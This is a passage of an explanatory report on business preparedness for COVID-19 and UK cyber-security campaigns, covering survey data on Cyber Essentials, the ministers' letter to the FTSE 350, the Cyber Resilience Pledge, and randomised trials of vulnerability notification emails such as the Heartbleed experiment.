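What neither government had prepared firms for was the length of the disruption. The Harvard poll had already found this weakness in 2009.

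| Measure | Could keep it up for 1–2 weeks | Could keep it up for more than 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Stagger shifts | 59% | 42% |
| Pay non-essential staff to stay at home | 51% | 22% |
| Keep employees apart at work | 44% | 26% |
| Keep employees and customers apart | 42% | 26% |

COVID-19 restrictions came and went for well over a year. Few firms could have paid idle staff for that long from their own money, however good their plans. In Britain, the government funded those wages through the furlough scheme until September 2021.

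The ability to work remotely may have been the most useful preparation, and it owed little to pandemic planning. In every CMI survey from 2007 to 2010, between 51% and 54% of managers said their organisation could work remotely to a great extent, and H1N1 made no visible difference to that share. The 2007 report warned that firms might find it impossible to expand remote access during a crisis, when suppliers would be overwhelmed. Many office-based firms nevertheless expanded it within weeks in spring 2020, helped by faster broadband and online software that had spread for commercial reasons.

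### Whether firms with plans did better

The CMI surveys and the Harvard polls do not provide good evidence on whether firms with pandemic plans coped better with COVID-19 than firms without them. The researchers asked about plans about a decade before the pandemic and did not return to the same organisations. A convincing answer would need a record, made before 2020, of which firms had a plan and had tested it, and a comparison of how similar firms in the same trade coped.

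Without that last condition, a comparison could be badly misleading. Suppose 65 of 100 consultancies and 25 of 100 restaurants have a plan. Every consultancy loses 10% of its sales in the pandemic and every restaurant loses 60%, whether or not it planned. The firms with plans lose 24% on average and those without lose 44%, so planning appears to have nearly halved the losses, although it made no difference.

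The same selection effect weakens the closest evidence from before the pandemic. In CMI's 2013 survey, 20% of organisations with continuity arrangements had recovered from a disruption faster than they expected, compared with 9% of those without. Revenue fell at 36% of the disrupted organisations with arrangements and 55% of those without. The organisations with arrangements were more often large or in the public sector, and public bodies such as councils do not lose customers in bad weather. The disruptions were mostly bad weather, illness and IT failures, which ended within days or weeks.

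Rehearsed plans may well have helped some firms in 2020, particularly in the first weeks, when they needed to know which staff could work from home and how to reach them. It would be unwise to put a number on the benefit.

### What the COVID-19 Inquiry has found

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, has examined the state's preparations in much more detail than those of firms. Its first report, *Module 1* (2024), covers the central structures and procedures for emergencies. Hallett concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, was written for influenza, and concentrated more on coping with a virus's effects than on stopping its spread.

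The government had based the absence figures it gave firms on the same idea, estimating how many staff would be off work while the disease ran its course. If ministers did not plan to close businesses, officials had no reason to tell firms to prepare for closure.

Hallett also found that officials had failed to learn enough from past exercises and outbreaks. The Inquiry's timeline of key exercises runs from 2003 to 2018, so the state had tested its plans often but, like some of the organisations in CMI's surveys, had left known faults in place. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, Hallett said better processes might have avoided some of the financial and human cost, and called for an independent statutory body to oversee preparation for emergencies.

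The Inquiry's sixth report, published on 20 October 2026, comes closest so far to examining businesses, because it covers adult social care and private companies run most English care homes. EconoTimes' *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Finds Care Home Failures as Families Describe Anger* (2026) reported that pandemic planning had treated the sector as an afterthought and left it poorly prepared. This criticism is mainly of public planning and does not show whether homes with their own written plans protected their residents better.

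The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) followed on 19 November. Hallett has yet to publish her findings on the economic response, which may have more to do with ordinary firms.

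## Cyber security campaigns for British businesses, 2012 to 2026

Few British firms had experienced a Y2K failure or a severe pandemic when officials asked them to prepare for one. Cyber attacks were more familiar, but officials were warning about rare disasters and most firms had experienced only minor attacks. In DSIT's survey in late 2025, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. About half of these had seen nothing worse than phishing, in which attackers use fake messages to trick staff. The median cost of a business's most disruptive attack was £0, and only about one in 20 affected businesses put the cost at £4,000 or more.

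### From ten steps to five controls

In 2012 the government published 10 Steps to Cyber Security, which divides managing cyber risk into ten parts, such as risk assessment, staff training and supplier checks. The guidance is meant for medium and large organisations and is demanding to follow in full. In late 2025 only 30% of large businesses, and 3% of all businesses, had acted on every part.

Cyber Essentials followed in June 2014 and requires much less. *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, an article by Anne W for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, describes its origins. The NCSC's forerunner had investigated attacks on several large organisations. It judged that capable attackers had used ordinary methods, and that one or more of five basic controls would have stopped each attack. The controls are firewalls, secure settings, limits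 on who can access what, protection against malicious software, and prompt updates.

Organisations assess themselves for the basic certificate, and an outside auditor tests those applying for the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus. Both certificates last 12 months. The government soon made certification a condition of some contracts involving sensitive or personal information.

| Date | Measure | Main audience |
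|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 10 Steps to Cyber Security | Medium and large organisations |
| June 2014 | Cyber Essentials | All organisations |
| By 2017 | Cyber Aware advertising and tips | Individuals and small businesses |
| April 2025 | Cyber Governance Code of Practice | Boards of medium and large organisations |
| May 2025 | Software Security Code of Practice | Firms that make or sell software |
| October 2025 | Ministers' letter | Heads of the largest companies |
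| February 2026 | Small-business campaign | Small businesses |
| July 2026 | Cyber Resilience Pledge | Mainly medium and large organisations |
| November 2026 | 75% discount on Cyber Essentials | SMEs |

Ministers also sent businesses an open letter about AI in April 2026. Nearly all these measures are voluntary. The main exception is the contract condition, which binds only firms that want government contracts.

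### Ten years of survey answers

The Cyber Security Breaches Survey, which the government has published every year since 2016, is the best record of whether these measures reached firms. The research company Ipsos telephones a random sample of businesses and asks to speak to the person most responsible for cyber security. Interviewers try each business at least seven times unless it takes part, refuses or turns out to be ineligible. The survey excludes sole traders, businesses with no IT, and public bodies other than schools and colleges, which DSIT reports separately.

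Since 2017 the interviewers have also named the main government schemes and asked whether people had heard of them. The table combines the latest results with earlier ones from DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025).

| Survey published | Cyber Aware | 10 Steps | Cyber Essentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 21% | 13% | 8% |
| 2018 | 29% | 14% | 9% |
| 2019 | 31% | 17% | 11% |
| 2020 | 31% | 19% | 13% |
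| 2021 | 34% | 18% | 14% |
| 2022 | 30% | 17% | 16% |
| 2023 | 27% | 14% | 14% |
| 2024 | 25% | 13% | 12% |
| 2025 | 24% | 12% | 12% |
| 2026 | 30% | 17% | 17% |

Recognition of the Cyber Aware campaign fell by ten percentage points between 2021 and 2025, then rose by six in 2026. Businesses with fewer than 10 staff, which DSIT calls micro businesses, account for most of both changes. Recognition among them fell from 34% in 2021 to 22% in 2025, then rose to 29% in 2026. The survey does not record how much advertising the government bought each year, so the fall could reflect less attention from firms or less advertising.

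These percentages probably overstate how many people know the schemes. In the latest survey, 21% of micro businesses said they had heard of the Software Security Code of Practice, and 14% said they had heard of Cyber Essentials. The code was a few months old and concerned companies that make or sell software, whereas Cyber Essentials had existed for 11 years. Some people probably said they had heard of the code because its name sounded plausible. They may do the same with "Cyber Aware", though that would not explain a rise in awareness from one year to the next.

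Interviewers also ask businesses where they have looked for advice, and do not suggest answers when asking by telephone. Only 1% name the NCSC. This is a much stricter test than recognising the name, since a firm can know about the NCSC without having gone to it for advice.

The survey is not good evidence that businesses' response to government guidance got better or worse. Among businesses that had seen guidance, the share that made a change fell from 48% to 38% in a year. But the survey had lengthened its list of schemes, so the later figure included people who knew only a new code and perhaps had little reason to act on it. As a share of all businesses, those that made a change rose from about 18% to 22%, which sampling error alone could produce.

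### More firms with the controls than with the certificate

The latest survey found that 17% of businesses knew of Cyber Essentials and 5% held the certification. More businesses, 24%, reported having controls in all five areas the scheme covers. Almost half of businesses pay an outside provider for cyber security, and much ordinary software comes with a firewall and malware protection already switched on, so a firm can be fairly well protected without having noticed a government campaign.

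However, the share of businesses with all five controls has not grown. It was 29% in the 2021 survey, 21% in 2025 and 24% in 2026. If the campaigns led more businesses to adopt these controls, other factors have offset the gain.

Even the 5% for certificate holders is probably too high, since it would mean about 71,000 certified businesses among the 1.42 million with employees. According to DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026), certification bodies awarded 61,430 certificates in the year to June 2026, 46,245 of them basic and 15,185 Plus. An organisation needs the basic certificate before it can get Plus, so the number of certified organisations is nearer 46,000. Some of those are charities or public bodies, which suggests that about 3% of businesses with employees are certified. Sampling error explains part of the difference. The survey also counts people who say their organisation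 adheres to the standard, and 18% of those asked about accreditations did not know.

Critics often quote an even lower figure. Muncaster (2026), in *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low*, compared the Cyber Essentials total with the UK's 5.7 million SMEs, which gives about 1%. About three-quarters of those businesses have no employees, and many sole traders have little to certify.

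### Large firms advanced and small firms slipped back

The overall percentages mostly describe micro businesses, which make up 81% of the total. Larger firms changed much more between the last two surveys.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large businesses (250 or more staff)** | | | |
| Hold Cyber Essentials | – | 21% | 35% |
| Require suppliers to hold it | – | 10% | 26% |
| **Small businesses (10 to 49 staff)** | | | |
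| Hold Cyber Essentials | – | 5% | 12% |
| Assessed cyber risks | 41% | 48% | 41% |
| Have a written cyber security policy | 51% | 59% | 52% |
| Have a continuity plan covering cyber security | 44% | 53% | 44% |
| Have cyber insurance | 49% | 62% | 55% |

Ipsos interviewed only 155 large businesses for the latest survey and 188 for the one before. The measured 14-point rise in certification is too large to be chance alone, but the true rise could be anywhere from about 5 to 23 points.

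The decline among small businesses is uncertain. The shares with risk assessments, written policies and continuity plans all rose by seven to nine points in 2025, and all fell by the same amount in 2026. Firms that write policies also tend to write continuity plans, so an unusually careful group of interviewees in 2025 would have raised all three figures, and the improvement may never have happened. Either way, by late 2025 small firms were no more likely to have these measures in place than two years earlier.

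More small firms nevertheless said they held the certificate. Cyber Essentials covers technical controls, so a firm can hold the certificate without a continuity plan. It is also easier for a customer to ask to see a certificate than to judge a supplier's plan. One interviewee at a small professional firm said its leaders "just want to tell clients we are secure".

### Campaigns or headlines

Between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, attackers disrupted several of Britain's best-known companies. They hit Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods in spring 2025, and Jaguar Land Rover at the end of August. The government published its two codes that same spring and wrote to the largest companies in October.

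Of these events, interviewees mostly mentioned the attacks. Someone at a large technology firm said that "the building cadence of catastrophic stories" had made the board less willing to take risks. The chief executive of a medium-sized wholesaler or retailer began asking questions after one publicised case. Firms' own experience is a less likely cause, because the share that detected an attack was 43% in both surveys. But DSIT's interviews cover only 44 organisations and are not always a guide to change, because its reports for the two years include the same passage on how small firms use guidance, with the same quotations.

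Charities are a rough comparison group, since they could see the same news and much of the same advertising. The share of charities that treated cyber security as a high priority fell from 68% to 60%, and their recognition of the three older schemes did not rise significantly. Perhaps attacks on shops and a carmaker seemed relevant to companies but not to charities. Charities may also have had less money, so this is only weak evidence that the headlines mattered.

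The October letter can explain very little of the change. Ipsos began interviewing on 11 August, so many people answered before ministers sent it. Ministers wrote to a few hundred of the UK's roughly 8,000 large businesses, so the 155 large businesses in the sample probably included only a handful of recipients.

Unlike the survey, the number of certificates shows steady growth. Certification bodies were awarding over 15,000 a year by 2019, according to NCSC's *Cyber Essentials*, and over 30,000 by 2022. They awarded about 51,000 in the year to June 2025 and 61,430 in the year to June 2026, a rise of 20%, which is roughly the average annual rate since 2022. If the attacks of 2025 or the ministers' letter had prompted a rush to get certified, the total should have risen faster than before.

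The small-business campaign of February 2026 came too late for the survey to cover, and it had no obvious effect on the number of certificates. The annual total rose by 2,340 between the end of March and the end of June 2026, compared with an average quarterly rise of about 2,560 over the year. Small firms may have improved their security without seeking a certificate, or may need longer to get one.

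The headlines probably did more than the campaigns to get boards' attention in 2025, and the existing schemes gave interested firms specific steps to take. Neither the headlines nor the campaigns seem to have changed the long-run growth of certification much.

### The letter to the largest companies

On 13 October 2025 four ministers and the heads of the NCSC and the National Crime Agency wrote to the chief executives and chairs of leading companies, including the whole FTSE 350, the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. In the UK government's *Ministerial letter on cyber security* (2025) they made three requests:

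- Make cyber risk a priority for the board, using the Cyber Governance Code, and rehearse how the company would keep going after a destructive attack.
- Sign up to Early Warning, a free NCSC service that tells organisations about possible attacks on their networks.
- Require suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials.

The letter gave instructions directly to the people who control budgets but set no deadline. The requests also differ greatly in difficulty. An employee can register for a free service in an afternoon, but a large company may need years to change its contracts with thousands of suppliers.

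To encourage the recipients, the ministers wrote that more than 90% of company boards saw cyber security as a critical priority. In the survey available at the time, the figure was 92% for medium businesses and 96% for large ones, but 72% for all businesses. The question was about a "high" priority rather than a "critical" one, and in bigger firms the person answering was often an IT manager describing the views of senior managers.

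The ministers asked companies to confirm that they had received the letter and to name a senior contact. The UK government's *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge Pack* later described an "excellent response from industry". However, replying takes almost no effort and does not show that a company did any of the three things.

### The Cyber Resilience Pledge

The government then turned the three requests into a public promise, which it announced in spring 2026 and launched at Downing Street on 7 July. It softened the request about suppliers, so signatories need only take a "risk-based approach" to requiring Cyber Essentials. According to DSIT's *Cyber Resilience Pledge declaration*, they also agree to publish the signed pledge on their website within two months and to report on progress every year. If they cannot carry out one of the actions, they must tell the department why. DSIT's *Frequently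 asked questions* (2026) confirms that nobody formally checks whether signatories keep the promise.

Fewer than 15 FTSE 350 companies had signed the pledge by its launch, according to The Record's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms*. That is about 4% of the companies that had received a personal letter nearly nine months earlier. The Record counted 70 founding signatories in all. Twenty were important government suppliers that officials had invited to sign through a separate agreement, and some others were small security consultancies that sell the kind of help the pledge promotes.

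Marks & Spencer signed the pledge, but SC Media's *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (2026) noted that the Co-op, Harrods and Jaguar Land Rover were missing. None of the three is in the FTSE 350. The Co-op belongs to its members, Harrods to Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and Jaguar Land Rover to the Indian company Tata Motors. A letter to FTSE 350 companies would miss some of the businesses whose failure would hurt the country most, unless officials added them separately.

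The number of signatories grew quickly from a low start, passing 140 by mid-September and 230 by early November, but the UK has over 40,000 medium and large businesses. More than 6,500 organisations joined Pledge 2000, the British Y2K scheme, though its commitments were much less demanding.

Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, also thought the number was low, but he told The Record he would be surprised if most FTSE 350 firms did not already meet an equivalent standard. He asked why a company should bother with Cyber Essentials if it already held a certificate covering many more controls.

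The survey partly supports him. In late 2025, 70% of large businesses had controls in all five areas, twice the share that held the certificate, and the figure for the FTSE 350 is probably higher. Certification can also be impractical for a big company. One large manufacturer told DSIT that its machines relied on old software that would not meet the requirements.

But the pledge's main requirement concerns suppliers, which the objection does not cover. Only 48% of large businesses had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, and 26% required any of them to hold Cyber Essentials. A company with excellent security can still suffer if a supplier's systems fail. After a 2024 attack on Synnovis, an IT and laboratory services provider, London hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments and operations. A FTSE 350 company may check its suppliers in other ways, such as by questionnaire,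 but the case for signing does not depend on whether the company itself needs the certificate.

MacColl suspected that the pledge was a step towards regulation, because British cyber policy tends to move from a code to a voluntary pledge and then to law. A poor response would give ministers evidence that companies will not act unless compelled. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would place duties on essential and digital services, was still in Parliament that autumn. The Record did not expect the government to enforce it until 2028.

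### The claim of 92% fewer insurance claims

Ministers told the companies in the October letter that organisations with Cyber Essentials are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. The figure has become the government's main evidence for the scheme. Feryal Clark, then cyber security minister, said in her October 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that the government could now prove the scheme worked.

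According to Anne W., the figure comes from the insurer that provides the free cover that comes with the certificate. It compares organisations that hold the certificate with those that do not. This creates a selection effect, because firms that choose to certify are probably already more careful about security and may have made fewer claims before they certified.

The terms of the free policy could also reduce the number of claims. It is available to firms with a turnover below £20 million that certify their whole organisation, according to The Stack's *What does Cyber Essentials require*. It covers up to £25,000 and excludes money stolen electronically, according to *Cyber Liability Insurance*, a page by IASME, which runs the scheme for the NCSC. Small firms also suffer fewer cyber crimes than large ones. In the latest survey, 17% of micro businesses reported one, compared with 48% of large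 businesses. Some owners may also forget that they have a policy they did not buy separately. In the same survey, 22% of businesses did not know whether they had cyber insurance.

An invented example shows how much such differences could lower claims. Suppose that 1,000 uncertified firms make 100 claims a year, half of them for stolen money, which the free policy would not cover. An otherwise identical group of 1,000 certified firms would then make 50 claims. If the certified firms are smaller and attackers hit them half as often, that falls to 25. If half of the victims also forget that they are insured, it falls to about 12. That is 88% fewer claims even if the five controls did nothing. To reach 92%, the controls would have to prevent only about a third of the remaining claims.

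The real differences may be much smaller than these, and the controls may explain most of the gap in claims. Some biases could also make certification look less effective than it is, because firms certify to win contracts involving sensitive data, which may attract attackers. To find out, the insurer could compare firms of similar size with the same kind of policy, or track firms before and after they certify. Until someone does that, the figure is evidence that certified firms make few claims, but not that certification reduces claims by 92%.

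The NCSC's original analysis of real attacks is better evidence that the controls work than the government's 2024 evaluation of the scheme, because the investigators could see which control would have stopped each attack. In the evaluation, Clark reported that 82% of certified organisations were confident the controls protected them against common threats, but these organisations had chosen the scheme and could not see the attacks it had prevented.

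### Contracts, insurance and price

A contract requirement gives a firm an immediate reason to act, because it may otherwise lose the work. A small technology firm told DSIT that it was looking into Cyber Essentials "purely because clients are asking for it". A large property company had required all new suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials Plus, because it wanted an auditor to test their security instead of relying on their own assurances. Some of the growth in certificates among small firms probably comes from demands like these. Large businesses made them far more often in 2026 than in 2025.

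Muncaster reported a government finding that none of the organisations that sought a certificate over the past year did so because a customer had asked. This is hard to believe, because it conflicts with the interviews and the government requires many of its own suppliers to be certified.

Contracts put little pressure on businesses that do not supply big companies, such as hotels and restaurants before Y2K and cafés and hairdressers now. Few businesses set requirements for their suppliers at all, and only 3% asked them for Cyber Essentials in the latest survey. Joint statements may not add much either. In October 2024 six banks and building societies agreed with the government only to explore a larger role for the certificate in their supplier checks.

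The free insurance policy that comes with Cyber Essentials certification is a modest reward, and the great majority of eligible firms have remained uncertified in the years it has been available. Paid insurance may put more pressure on firms to certify. One charity told DSIT that cover would be "prohibitively expensive" without at least Cyber Essentials, and another was considering Cyber Essentials Plus for insurance purposes, though it had never found the basic standard very useful. Insurers check what their customers do because they pay for the losses, but they can only influence firms that want cover.

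Persuasion reaches the most firms but has the weakest effect on each. Certificate holders tend to renew, whatever first led them to certify. Nearly three-quarters of the basic certificates in the latest year were renewals, so only about 12,000 organisations certified for the first time. Joseph Jarnecki, also of RUSI, complained in The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* that the government had offered carrots without sticks. But he doubted that making the certificate compulsory for everyone would be worth the cost of enforcing it.

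In November 2026 the new Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which had taken over cyber security policy from DSIT, announced a 75% discount on certification for SMEs. DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) gives the reduced price as £80 to £125 plus VAT. Pledge signatories can also refer groups of small suppliers for free certification, so these suppliers have a request from a customer and no fee to pay. During the Y2K campaign, small firms were slow to take up training places until the government dropped a nominal charge.

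The discount should matter most to firms that already have the five controls but no certificate. On the survey's figures, these are about 19% of businesses, or 270,000 firms, and the fee may be most of what certification would cost them. Three-quarters of businesses would have to change their systems first. A discount of a few hundred pounds would make little difference to the small health and social care business that could not find £18,000 for new computers.

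## General alerts and direct notification of security weaknesses

In their October 2025 letter, British ministers warned chief executives that cyber attacks were a serious threat, but they could not tell any one company what was wrong with its network. Scanning the internet sometimes makes this possible, because a scan reveals which computers run software with a known fault. Researchers have used such scans to run controlled experiments on direct notification.

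### Shields Up

In February 2022, while Russia was threatening to invade Ukraine, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure such as power and water, issued a general alert called Shields Up. *US enterprises at risk; Russian cyberattacks could disrupt public safety, critical infrastructure* (Henriquez, 2022) reported the alert on 17 February, a week before the invasion. CISA reasoned that Russia had attacked Ukrainian systems in about 2015 and knew that cutting off power or communications puts pressure on a government. In the notice, which HSToday's *Shields Up* reproduces, CISA warned that every organisation in the country was at risk.

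CISA reissued the alert on 25 February, the day after the invasion. According to the law firm Sidley's note *U.S. Government Issues Warning of Threat Against U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, CISA knew of no specific, credible threat to the United States but wanted every organisation, large or small, to be prepared. The message was honest, but it gave a dental practice or a furniture maker little reason to think the warning applied to them.

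The advice was more concrete than the description of the threat. In its *Shields Up* guidance, CISA asked organisations to require anyone connecting remotely to give a second proof of identity besides a password, and to install updates, starting with those that fixed faults attackers were already using. On 20 April, CISA (2022) and partner agencies repeated both requests, also recommended staff training and monitoring of remote desktop connections, and pointed readers to the Shields Up page for new information.

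The alert was still circulating in November 2022, nine months after the first notice, when a local body posted a copy of the guidance under the title *Russian Threat Overview & Guidance on Adopting a Heighted Cyber Security Posture*. CISA does not appear to have announced an end to the alert. A security team can work longer hours for a few weeks but not indefinitely, so an open-ended request for a "heightened" posture becomes hard to tell apart from ordinary advice.

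No good public measure exists of how organisations responded. CISA sent the same message to everyone, so there was no comparison group, and the war dominated the news at the time. The United States did not suffer a destructive Russian attack on its infrastructure in the following months, which could mean that defences had improved or that Russia never tried. CISA could have measured some of the response by scanning for out-of-date software before and after the alert, though scans would reveal much less about passwords and staff training.

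### The Heartbleed experiment

Heartbleed was a fault in OpenSSL, software that many websites use to encrypt their connections. The fault let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. It became public on 7 April 2014, and the enormous publicity amounted to a general alert. Nearly all of the most prominent websites fixed it within a day, but patching stalled after two weeks, with 2.4% of encrypted web servers still vulnerable.

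Researchers who had been tracking the fault then wrote to the people responsible for the vulnerable machines. Their scan on 24 April found 588,686 such machines. They left out embedded devices, which administrators often could not fix, and machines registered to two organisations that did not manage them. For the remaining 212,805 machines, they found 4,648 contact addresses that network operators publish for reports of abuse. The researchers split the contacts at random into two groups, emailed one on 28 April and the other on 7 May, and scanned the machines every eight hours. Each email listed the recipient's vulnerable machines and linked to a recovery guide.

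Within a day, 20.6% of the first group had patched at least one machine, compared with 10.8% of the group still waiting for an email. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%, so the emails had raised the rate by nearly half. The second group caught up once it received its emails, and both groups levelled off at about 57%. Because everyone eventually received an email, the trial cannot show how many of the second group would have patched without one.

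The researchers also surveyed operators who had replied warmly. All 17 who answered already knew about Heartbleed and had done some work on it before the email arrived. Most of those who explained why some machines were still vulnerable had missed them or did not control them directly. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that these operators needed a list of the machines they had overlooked rather than more persuasion.

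More than 77% of the first group never replied, yet 59% of those silent contacts had patched something within three weeks, so replies were a poor guide to action. Site owners were also supposed to replace the digital certificates whose secret keys might have leaked, but only 10% of the sites known to have been vulnerable did so. Of these, 14% reused the old key, which defeated the purpose.

### Trials with less famous weaknesses

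Heartbleed was famous, so the experiment could not show whether emails work for a fault that few people have heard of. Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, tested emails about three such faults. They found 45,770 industrial control devices, which run equipment in places such as factories and large buildings, open to anyone on the internet. Another 180,611 machines had firewalls that protected them less well against traffic using the newer internet addressing system, IPv6, than against traffic using the older one. The third group was 83,846 "amplifiers", badly configured servers that attackers use to flood other people's websites with traffic.

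The researchers randomly assigned the contacts to different messages and routes, and left some operators of control devices and amplifiers unwarned as a control group. They had to warn all the owners of misconfigured firewalls before another team published its findings, so they used the 25 days before the emails as a rough substitute for a control group. After two weeks, the best message had tripled the rate of fixes for industrial controls and multiplied it by 2.4 for firewalls, but had no measurable effect for amplifiers. At most 18% of contacts had fixed anything.

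In Germany, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016) ran a similar trial on vulnerable websites, described in *Hey, You Have a Problem*. The emails produced a statistically significant but marginal improvement, and after a month 74.5% of the sites were still open to attack. This was mostly a delivery problem, as only 2,064 of 35,832 reports (5.8%) reached someone who could read them. About 40% of those who read a report then fixed the problem, which works out at roughly 830 fixes, or 2.3% of the reports sent.

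To find out what was going wrong, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues ran a second trial, reported in *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), on about 24,500 of the world's million most popular websites. Some had accidentally published the folder where Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, stores a project's history, which can include passwords. Others ran an outdated version of WordPress, a program for building websites, that had two known faults. The researchers sent each of six groups a different version of the email and sent a seventh group none. They followed up with two reminders and checked every site daily for six weeks.

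| Trial | Weakness | Result | Measured after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, 2014 | Heartbleed | 39.5% with an email, 26.8% without | 8 days |
| Li and colleagues, 2016 | Industrial controls | 3 times the rate without an email | 2 weeks |
| Li and colleagues, 2016 | IPv6 firewalls | 2.4 times the rate without an email | 2 weeks |
| Li and colleagues, 2016 | Amplifiers | No significant difference | 2 weeks |
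| Stock and colleagues, 2018 | Exposed Git folders | 24.1% with an email, 13.0% without | 6 weeks |
| Stock and colleagues, 2018 | Outdated WordPress | 16.5% with an email, 14.2% without | 6 weeks |

The first four rows show the percentage of contacts who fixed at least one machine, though a contact might have many machines. The last two rows show the percentage of individual websites fixed, which is a stricter measure.

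### What changed the response

Warnings worked better when they went directly to the people responsible for the affected systems. Li and colleagues sent some of their warnings through national computer emergency response teams, which coordinate each country's response to cyber incidents. They asked the American team, US-CERT, which later became part of CISA, to pass others on. Two days later, 9.8% of the firewall contacts who had received a detailed email directly had made a fix, compared with 3.1% of those warned through the national teams and 1.4% through US-CERT. The US-CERT result was no better than sending no warning. The researchers suspected that US-CERT had not forwarded the warnings, and one national team confirmed that it had received none.

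Finding a direct address is hard. Stock and colleagues wrote to the registered contact for each website and to standard addresses such as "security@" and "info@". In the first round, 85% of the emails to "security@" bounced. Fewer emails to "info@" bounced, but that address usually leads to a front office. Spam filters probably stopped many more emails. About 10% of recipients using Google's mail service appeared to open the email, compared with 37% at smaller providers. Google handled almost a third of the mail that got through.

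The evidence on whether the sender's identity matters is mixed. Emails with a verified digital signature did no better than ordinary ones, and an automated sender did as well as a named researcher. Stock and colleagues noted that the sender's reputation had made no difference in an earlier experiment either. But when they surveyed recipients, 14 volunteered that they did not know or trust the sender, and one "had to google you to know it was not phishing". Most of the answers came from people who had fixed the fault, so the survey probably missed many who deleted the email as a scam.

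A government agency would be better known than a foreign university, but criminals can exploit that by impersonating it. Britain's NCSC publishes advice on spotting scammers who claim to be from the NCSC. More recent research has also focused on credibility. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021) studied a data protection fault they found on 12.7% of 1.3 million websites, and described effective notification as a matter of trust, framing and support.

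In Li and colleagues' trial, messages with full explanations had produced about 55% more fixes than short messages after two days, but the gap later narrowed and was not statistically significant. Linking to an explanation on a website worked poorly because only 16.8% of the recipients visited it. People also distrust links in unexpected emails. Messages translated into German or Dutch did worse, apparently because recipients found it odd that an American university would write to them in their own language.

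The two teams got different results from reminders. Li and colleagues found that a second email had no effect. In the German trial, the gap in fix rates between Git sites that had been emailed and those that had not grew from 7 percentage points to 11 in the two weeks after the first reminder, and more people read the report just after that reminder arrived. The second reminder produced no more fixes. Every site that received the first email also received the reminders, so some of the growth may have come from people who were slow to deal with the original message. One reminder looks worthwhile, but the evidence for sending more is weak.

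Paper letters and telephone calls did slightly better than email but took much more work. The German researchers chose sites that had not reacted to any email and contacted 364 of them by letter, telephone, web form, social media or a hand-picked email address. Nobody read the report after an email to one of the 91 hand-picked addresses. About a quarter of the owners of Git sites read it after a letter or a call, though these groups had only 30 and 20 members. The whole effort took about 60 hours and led to 19 fixes, or about three hours per fix.

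### Why the effects were modest

One group in the 2018 trial received emails containing an image that loaded when the recipient opened the message, so the researchers could track how many recipients they lost at each step.

| | Exposed Git folders | Outdated WordPress |
|---|---|---|
| Sites emailed | 1,548 | 2,370 |
| Opened the email | 490 (32%) | 642 (27%) |
| Then read the full report | 129 (26%) | 96 (15%) |
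| Then fixed the fault | 96 (74%) | 32 (33%) |

The largest drops in numbers came before recipients had read the report. The figures for opened emails are minimums, because some mail programs block tracking images. Some people also fixed the fault after reading only the email, which helps to explain why 24% of this Git group fixed it although the end of the table shows only 6%.

The WordPress column shows a different problem, since two-thirds of the owners who read the report did not fix the fault. The researchers wrote to 360 owners who had read a report without acting and got 15 replies. Six of the 15 thought they didn't need to fix it, some because they planned to abandon WordPress. Others worried that an update would break other parts of the site, and one had forgotten. Some of these decisions were reasonable, so people running a campaign should not expect every recipient to act.

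Trials also get weaker results when they begin after many careful owners have already fixed the fault. WordPress can update itself automatically, so by the time researchers looked for old versions, most careful owners had already updated. Among owners who read the report, those who fixed the fault had last changed their site's content 60 days earlier on average, compared with 115 days for those who did not. The American trial had a similar problem. Earlier campaigns had already contacted the amplifiers' operators, and criminals were already using the machines in attacks, so the people still running them had ignored both the warnings and the attacks.

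Many sites also had nobody with time to deal with a warning. Of 173 owners who answered a question about staffing, 53% had one person handling security and 5% had nobody. *Make notifications great again*, a study of badly configured internet name servers, notes that a warning can go to the wrong recipient, or the recipient can distrust, overlook or misunderstand it, and that these problems multiply as the number of warnings grows.

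Stronger pressure gets more attention. Google warns people who search for a hacked website, and sometimes its browser warnings also stop visitors before they reach it. A study of 760,935 such incidents in 2014 and 2015 found that owners cleaned up 43% of sites with a search warning alone, 55% with browser warnings and emails as well, and over 75% when Google could contact the owner directly. But Google could directly contact only owners who had registered for its free tools, and they were probably more attentive to begin with. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, studied the harsher method of quarantining a vulnerable system until its owner had fixed it. Quarantine is hard to ignore, but it could also stop a firm from trading because of a fault that might never have caused any harm.

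### The American list of exploited weaknesses

CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities falls between a general alert and a direct notification. It names specific product faults that attackers are already exploiting, but each organisation has to work out whether it owns the product. According to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*, in early December 2026 the catalogue had 1,814 entries with a remediation deadline, and 75 of those deadlines had fallen in the previous 60 days.

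The deadlines bind only civilian federal agencies. CISA "strongly urges" everyone else to fix the listed faults promptly, for example in a June 2026 alert that Cal Poly, a Californian university, republished. This allows a useful comparison, because agencies and firms see the same list but only agencies have to act on it.

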